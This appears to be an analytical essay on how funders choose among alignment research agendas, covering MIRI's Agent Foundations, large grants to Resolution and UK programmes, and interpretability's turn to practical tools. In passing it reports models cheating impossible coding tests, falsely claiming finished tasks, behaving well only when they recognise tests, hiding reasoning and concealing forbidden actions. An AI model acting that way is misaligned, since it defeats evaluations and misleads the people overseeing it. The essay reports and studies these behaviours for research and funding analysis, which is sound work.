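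Eight months after MIRI announced the largest of these grants, Soares wrote in its *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the main project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The project had aimed to find a new basis for AI that people could align, without relying on the methods behind deep learning. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or his team had gone about it badly. But he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so a project that moved too slowly was not worth continuing even if its ideas were sound.

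Agent Foundations continued on a smaller scale. MIRI kept the team at the same size but did not try to expand it. The institute's favourite public work of 2020 included Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which model an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

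By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its priorities. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the long run. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave. Yudkowsky and Soares increasingly doubted that this type of work could produce significant results in time. Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote in August that MIRI had "eliminated" it. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) explained that he had spent much of the year on the decision, and then on looking for jobs and grants.

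MIRI stopped funding Agent Foundations because it expected the research to produce too little, too late. This was a judgement about whether the work was worth pursuing and does not imply that the theory was false. One reader found the decision puzzling because MIRI now wanted governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a halt would give slow theoretical research the time it needed. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership lacked enough hope in Agent Foundations to keep funding it, although the employee was glad that the work existed. Another reader had wanted the team kept together in case AI systems could one day speed up its research, but came to think that the team would do better in an organisation that believed in the work.

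At the end of that year, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI (2025) worked mainly on communications and governance, though it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares had written the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the general public, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked its first anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies.

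Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave MIRI another $10 million in early 2026 (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). By then the Agent Foundations team had been gone for a year and a half, so the gift isn't evidence that he had come to believe in the team's research.

### Did Open Philanthropy choose well?

The first grant was reasonable given what Open Philanthropy knew in 2016. The sum was modest, hardly anyone else was working on the problem, and the adviser who knew the subject best was the most hopeful. The 2017 grant is harder to defend because one review was the main reason for more than doubling the yearly amount. Still, the possible gain was large, and Open Philanthropy was candid about the remaining doubts.

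The 2020 grant has the least support in the published record. In December 2019 MIRI had described its progress on the 2017 projects as steady but its concrete results as disappointing. Outsiders could not check even this assessment, because most of the work was secret. The committee may have had private information that justified a bigger grant. If it did, Open Philanthropy could have said so without revealing the research.

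Whether funding MIRI was a good choice in hindsight depends on the goal. If the goal was a method for making advanced AI safe, the advisers' scepticism has held up well so far. Agent Foundations has not produced such a method, and MIRI itself gave up on getting one from it in time. Deep learning has also become the basis of the most capable AI systems, the development that made the advisers most doubtful.

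If the goal was to understand reasoning and agency better, the agenda has a stronger claim. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. The employee also thought MIRI's ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing. Failure doesn't show that the bet was wrong, but an insider's opinion is weak evidence that it was right.

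A critic in that discussion asked what MIRI had worked on recently, what it had cost, which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. The employee answered that MIRI tries many unusual things with a small chance of success and suits donors who accept that, while donors who want a specific, measurable product should give less. That fairly describes high-risk research, but donors who accept the risk still need a record of the failures, because without one they cannot tell whether the successes were frequent or valuable enough to make up for them.

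Defenders of the agenda can reply that few people ever tried it. A reader of MIRI's January 2024 update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, and noted that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly. Slow progress by such a small group is weak evidence that the problem is insoluble. But this does not show that the group deserved more money, since a funder could instead have supported people with different assumptions.

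Judging Agent Foundations against the full $14.6 million would be unfair, since MIRI spent much of that on other work, and no one can calculate the agenda's share from the published grants. Open Philanthropy could have avoided this problem by earmarking some of the money for Agent Foundations and giving the rest as general support. It would then have known how much it had paid for the research it doubted, and could have decided separately whether to continue funding each part.

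## Choosing among immature alignment agendas today

In 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, awarded $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit, for theoretical alignment research that may well fail. That is about eleven times the total of the four grants it made to MIRI between 2016 and 2020 for similarly uncertain theoretical work.

### Who pays, and for what reasons

Resolution's founders come from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and from Timaeus, which uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want good reasons to expect that it will behave as intended in untested situations. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Mathematicians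 have proved such guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms. Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks, but hopes to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions.

Resolution admits that all its research bets could fail and that it knows of none that is highly likely to succeed alone, but it hopes that partial successes will fill each other's gaps. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the flaws in a claim. Game theory might show that the debaters' best strategies are safe, but this is useless if training never reaches those strategies, which is a question for learning theory.

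According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is a base sum, part of which Resolution will pass on to other groups. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions keep Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution cannot use, but they do not test whether any of the research is working. A funder could also tie some of the money to a scientific result. For instance, Resolution might use learning theory to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar tasks, and let outsiders check the prediction.

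Coefficient Giving took six weeks from the first conversation to confirm the grant. Favaloro, who made grants for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, had earlier said that a shortage of grantmaking staff was holding back its funding, and that it had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. One large grant eases the staff shortage because the funder evaluates one organisation instead of dozens of projects. But it also leaves most of the choices between agendas to Resolution's research directors.

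Britain's Alignment Project spreads its money more widely. UK AISI's alignment team ran it with £30 million, offering up to £1 million per project, occasionally more, to researchers in fields from cognitive science to information theory. UK AISI justifies this by arguing that today's methods for training and controlling AI will probably not be enough for future systems. OpenAI has added money, and its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts typical grants at £50,000 to £1 million, so £30 million would fund between 30 and 600 projects. OpenAI left the selection to the existing expert reviewers, which makes sense for a company whose products the research may criticise.

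The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. It asked mathematicians to design languages in which people, and later AI systems, could describe part of the world and state what an AI controller must not do there. A proof certificate that others can check quickly would show that the controller meets the specification. ARIA's *Funded projects* now gives the aim as using fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the physical equipment they control, and the programme's open call is for cybersecurity. At least eleven of the theory projects continue and at least seven are closed, including one on learning theory led by Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism MIRI had admired. A project may close because its grant has ended, so the closures do not show that ARIA lost faith in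 the theory. Cybersecurity has an advantage as a first application, because people can say fairly exactly what a secure program must not do.

| Programme | Sum | How it spreads the money |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | One organisation with several research areas |
| Alignment Project | £30 million | Many projects, typically £50,000 to £1 million each |
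| Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Teams working on parts of one plan |

Other funders use different criteria. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes "hits-based giving", which means accepting a high risk of failure when success could be very valuable, as venture capitalists do. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* rules out technical work unless it is ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals was broader, covering 21 research directions, from adversarial testing to theory.

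Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide direct AI safety grants worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the total will soon exceed $1 billion. At $1 billion, 50 grantmakers would each direct an average of $20 million a year. The comparison with venture capital is also limited because investors eventually learn from a company's profits whether they were right, whereas a funder of alignment research may never get such a clear answer, or may get it too late.

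### Research against a deadline

Resolution says superintelligence may arrive within a few years. If so, alignment meets Shaw's moral condition for urgent science but not his condition that researchers can predictably obtain the knowledge in time.

A deadline can reverse the ranking of two agendas. Suppose that a slow agenda needs five years and has a 0.1 chance of a result worth 100, while a fast one needs one year and has a 0.6 chance of a result worth 10. Their costs are equal, and a result is worthless if it comes after the deadline. Nobody knows when the deadline is, so let *h* be the chance that it arrives in any given year. The expected gains are

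slow: 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *h*)⁵,

fast: 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *h*).

| Chance per year that the deadline arrives | Slow agenda | Fast agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 6 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 4.2 |

The slow agenda is better only if the yearly chance of superintelligence arriving is below about 12 per cent. Two funders who agree about the science may therefore back different agendas because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Stating that disagreement openly would help, because they could then stop arguing about the mathematics.

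AI tools complicate this further because they speed up research. If they halved the time both agendas need, then at 20 per cent a year the slow agenda's expected gain would rise from 3.3 to 5.7, and the fast one's only from 4.8 to 5.4. A general speed-up favours long projects. But the tools also speed up AI development, and if they brought the deadline closer by the same factor, the expected gains would return to 3.3 and 4.8.

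Resolution hopes to gain more from AI tools than its competitors do. It argues that theory makes research easier to automate, because a proof can rule out many bad ideas that would otherwise need experiments. When it launched, coding agents could already run experiments, and AI had recently disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. Resolution concedes that AI systems still lack the best researchers' judgement about which theorems and experiments are worth the effort, and that automation may not work in time.

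### How progress on proxies can mislead

Automated research is useful only if somebody can tell whether it is right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI does the research that people need to judge whether the next generation is safe. The paper is one of the most detailed accounts of how this plan could go wrong, and two of its four authors, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, are founders of Resolution, which is pursuing this plan.

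Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI systems doing the research are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of their own. The plan could still fail, because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then judge how much they can infer from a good result about the system they care about. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people are systematically bad at such judgements and have no clear criteria for checking them. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but here a mistake could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices.

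Proxy problems seriously weaken Laudan's rate of progress as a guide to which agendas deserve work. If an agenda's problems are all proxies, solving them quickly does not show that anyone is getting closer to a safe system. Training AI researchers on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The published record would then appear to improve whether or not the research did.

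Current models make errors of this sort. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks in 29 per cent of cases. People can still catch most of these errors easily, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the errors to become harder to catch as tasks become more difficult to check.

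Even a collection of sound papers can mislead if they share an assumption. Suppose people initially see a 20 per cent chance that a new model is scheming. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02 per cent. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption, in which case their results reveal nothing about the model. The chance of scheming is then roughly

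0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 0.02,

or 2 per cent, about eighty times as high. AI researchers make this more likely, because copies of one model share their training and so tend to share their mistakes.

The effort of checking results also limits how much work AI tools can save. If a result takes 9 units of effort to produce and 1 to check, cutting the production effort to a tenth reduces the total from 10 to 1.9. If the results also become three times as hard to check, the total is 3.9.

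Funders can't solve this problem by asking an AI system which agendas to back, because judging whether a research direction is worth pursuing is itself hard to supervise, according to Bowkis and colleagues. They suggest measuring how good AI systems are at such tasks by giving them records of completed projects whose outcomes the systems have not seen and comparing their performance with people's. Such a predictive validity study of AI reviewers would be more informative about research that resembles past projects than about attempts to align systems that do not exist yet.

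### Researchers who want different things

Judging expected gain also requires some agreement about what counts as a gain. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three aims that researchers call "alignment". Some researchers want AI to reliably do what its developers intend. Others want to avoid harm to society, such as discrimination or misinformation, which a system can cause even when it works as its developers intended. A third group wants to prevent advanced AI from taking control from people.

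One project can serve some of these aims and harm another. Reducing how often a language model invents facts makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. But a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object that this also makes the model more competent, and perhaps more aware of when people are testing it. Similarly, training a model to avoid offensive remarks in its written reasoning will please users, but it may also teach the model to hide its intentions.

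Suppose the three groups value a project at 8, 5 and −4. The average is 3, a modestly positive rating that none of them gave. A funder has to state its aim before it can interpret such scores, just as Šešelja and colleagues' definition of pursuit-worthiness requires a set of goals.

The aims may rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves more than one aim without much hindering the others. For example, removing harmful material from training data may help to prevent both takeovers and harm to society. They are less optimistic about independent evaluations, since an auditor might look for demographic bias when the danger is that a system can copy itself, or the reverse. Their examples show that conflicts are possible, but not how common they are. They suggest measuring, for instance, how often methods that reduce invented facts also improve the abilities a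 model would need for scheming.

The disagreement is about facts as well as values. Hardly anyone wants AI to take over, so people who give low priority to preventing a takeover mostly think one is unlikely. Evidence could change minds on either side, even if the two sides still disagree about what a good society looks like.

### Interpretability changes course

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts, have recently revised their view of what is worth pursuing, and have done much of this publicly. Their most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer networks completely. Dario Amodei, who was one of MIRI's reviewers and now heads Anthropic, compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model's inner workings, and hoped researchers would achieve it before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. The field grew from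 a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the leader of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. By the time of the interview, Nanda thought the most ambitious aim was probably dead.

In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer models completely and would instead use whatever partial understanding it had to solve specific safety problems.

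One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, on which it spent much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection, in the hope that people can interpret each one. Researchers measured how accurately this reconstruction matched the original activity and how few features it needed. They improved on both measures, but could not say whether a smaller error made the method more likely to lead to real understanding.

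Nanda and colleagues learned more from trying these features on practical tasks than from the earlier measurements, which had shown rapid progress on a proxy with no clear connection to the goal. They had predicted that a classifier built on the features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. Results were also poor when they used the features to make a model forget something. The team now chooses a test by asking whether success would make it more confident that it is getting closer to its goal.

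Its main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had dropped to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Without a complete account of the network, Jack Lindsey's team found the pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time.

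Nanda and colleagues accepted that the older aim might succeed with more time and investment. Some critics went further. In the discussion of the post, Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic, called the outcome entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's reverence for a few admired researchers. He had left interpretability out of a research agenda in 2021 and has since described the quest for it as misguided, so his criticism is not just hindsight. But a team's decision to stop is weak evidence that the goal is unreachable, and one correct forecast does not show how reliable the forecaster is.

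Richard Ngo objected to the change for nearly the opposite reason. He argued that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will be useful, preferably within ten years, will miss the most important discoveries. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Another participant replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so people who believe these can reduce the risk should usually prefer them. Ngo's argument is a good reason to let some researchers follow their curiosity, but Newton's success doesn't show how often this works, because most of the curious people who found nothing have been forgotten.

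*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that interpretability researchers who have to beat simpler methods on a benchmark will keep whatever raises the score, even if nobody understands the model any better. That would be the opposite of the mistake researchers made with sparse autoencoders, when they pursued a measure of understanding that turned out to be of little use.

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic described a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand networks fully. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new ways of describing how models think. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing their reasoning down, which Claude Mythos 5.2 does much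 better than earlier Claude models, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. Another is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

These reasons, which concern urgency and usefulness, give Anthropic grounds for spending its time differently, but they do not make it less likely that people could understand a network completely.

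Work on the older aim has continued. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic, August 2026) examines connections in a single-layer model that look important but do nothing useful. Such connections are one obstacle to reading a network like a program. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire, November 2026) reports that individual neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed, because they are sparse and predictable and people can describe them concisely. Researchers had turned to methods like sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed too confusing to study.

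The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors. This shows that a well-informed company thinks the work may be worth paying for, but it isn't independent evidence that the findings are right.

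### One choice, step by step

A charitable funder with money for one more small team could support the ambitious attempt to read neural networks like programs, or the development of pragmatic tools that detect misbehaviour a model does not put into words.

The funder should first separate what it accepts from what it might pursue. It can accept that Lindsey's team exposed hidden misbehaviour in one model, but not yet that such tools will expose misbehaviour in a more capable model, or that describing neurons will lead to an understanding of a whole network.

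The pragmatic agenda has the better record, since it has already solved a problem that mattered. The ambitious agenda has more untested fertility, because the new results on neurons suggest what to do next, and full success would help with almost every problem in alignment, including ones nobody has thought of.

To compare gains, the funder could use the invented figures above for the fast and slow agendas, which roughly fit the two cases. If the deadline has a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, the pragmatic agenda leads 4.8 to 3.3.

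These are the gains from a first team, but the funder is paying for an extra one. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability, and Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. Suppose another pragmatic team would therefore add only half as much as the first, or 2.4. Suppose also that so few researchers remain on the ambitious agenda that a new team would still add nearly the full 3.3. The funder should then choose the ambitious agenda, even though it considers the pragmatic one more promising overall. The advice that small fields should concentrate on their best approach does not apply here, because the best approach already has plenty of people.

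AI companies also have reason to pay for pragmatic tools, since they need to monitor the models they sell. A charitable funder can add more by supporting work that companies are giving up.

The choice depends on guesses, so the funder should check how wrong they could be. With these figures, the ambitious agenda is the better choice as long as its chance of success is above

2.4 / (100 × 0.8⁵) ≈ 0.073.

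The assumed chance was 10 per cent, so a fairly small error would change the answer. Evidence from grant reviews gives no reason to think anyone can tell a 7 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance for a young research programme.

It would therefore be better to begin with a one-year pilot than to commit to five years. The team could describe the neurons of a medium-sized network and give the descriptions to outsiders, who would use them to predict how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. A second group would make the same predictions after seeing only examples of the network's behaviour. If the first group doesn't predict better than the second, the funder should stop. If it does, success is more likely and the next grant is easier to defend. The funder should publish this rule at the start, because the team could otherwise point to some other measure that had improved, as researchers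 did with sparse autoencoders.

### Would the money do more good elsewhere?

All of this assumes that alignment research deserves funding. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures society already needs, and that people should invest now in reducing harm from AI and making institutions more resilient. For instance, public bodies need ways to cope when AI agents flood them with applications and comments.

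One part of the argument is that human values are too varied and changeable to serve as a fixed target, and AI may itself change them. Another is that nobody can guarantee that a complex system will meet its target in every situation. Even checking simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete, which means no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. Rare failures also add up, since a system that fails once in a million uses will fail about ten times a day if people use it ten million times a day.

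The third part is that well-behaved systems can produce bad results together. Großmann cites an experiment with models trained to follow Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Organisations of several such agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents, but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.

The results about computation concern the worst case. Großmann accepts that people can solve narrower problems under restricted conditions, and engineers may be able to design systems that are easier to check. ARIA's programme relies on this. The guarantees it seeks would hold only if its description of the world were accurate, a condition that is harder to meet for an AI system that deals with the public than for industrial equipment.

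A method can also be valuable without solving the whole problem. If alignment research made failures ten times rarer, the system in the example would fail once a day instead of ten times. Großmann does not deny this and calls alignment an important form of risk control.

Showing that money should move from alignment to resilience requires comparing what a little extra money would achieve in each. Großmann does not attempt this comparison. It may well favour resilience in some cases, since there are simple precautions that hardly anyone has taken. But the two kinds of spending often address different dangers. Better procedures for handling public comments, for example, would not help much against a system trying to escape human control.

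People who work on alignment are also probably not telling everyone else to wait. Großmann cites MIRI as an example of treating alignment as a problem to solve once and for all, but MIRI wants to stop AI development until somebody has solved it, which is a demand for immediate political action. His argument is more convincing as a warning to companies and governments that might treat a well-aligned model as a reason to do nothing else.

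### Why promise cannot justify a release

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the field needs productive mistakes more than perfect answers. He would not have bet on any existing proposal, but he thought a wrong one could still move research forward by revealing something about the problem. This is a good attitude for someone choosing what to work on. Resolution similarly counts evidence that alignment is hard among its hoped-for results.

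Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, appears to want the opposite, a regime of "extreme rigour" in which researchers examine every safety claim as though it were false. Most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something, and report its average performance. Researchers who claim a system is safe must show that it will not do certain things, even in the worst case and even if it behaves differently during testing. Navaie therefore wants stricter evidence for safety claims as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

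Shimi and Navaie can both be right, because funding an agenda and releasing a system carry different risks. A funder that gives $5 million to an agenda with a 5 per cent chance of success will probably lose the money, but the grant can still be a good bet. A company that releases a powerful system because such an agenda might have made it safe will probably have released an unsafe system, and other people will bear most of the harm.

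Many good reasons to fund an alignment agenda are irrelevant to whether a company should release a system built with its methods. An agenda may deserve money because few people work on it, a test would be cheap, or it could help with many other problems, but none of these facts makes the system safer. A deadline is a good reason to start several lines of research at once, but it does not make their results more reliable. Before releasing a system, a company needs evidence about that system that justifies accepting it as safe.

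Such evidence is hard to get even when the tests go well. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3 per cent, because a model with that rate would pass them all about 5 per cent of the time. At a million uses a day, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests, which was not true of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

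A proof would not remove the need for other evidence. Resolution says that its proofs will concern simplified cases and that even a formal proof will leave doubts that experiments could reduce. If its researchers proved that debate is safe under certain assumptions, a company would still have to show that its own training met those assumptions, or came close enough.

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification. Following the code would make it easier for others to check a claim that a system is safe, but would not certify that the claim is true. The code might do harm if funders applied all of it to early work, because researchers with a rough idea would spend their time on documentation. Navaie provides for different levels of strictness, and it would be sensible to require the most from research that people cite when deciding whether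 to release a system.

Independent checks of alignment research seem to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations and four reported results for worst-case or adversarial conditions, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Ten papers are too few for a precise estimate, and only Navaie classified them. If a fifth of all alignment papers had such a check, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11 per cent of the time. Even then, four out of five papers that a company might cite to defend a release would lack an independent check.
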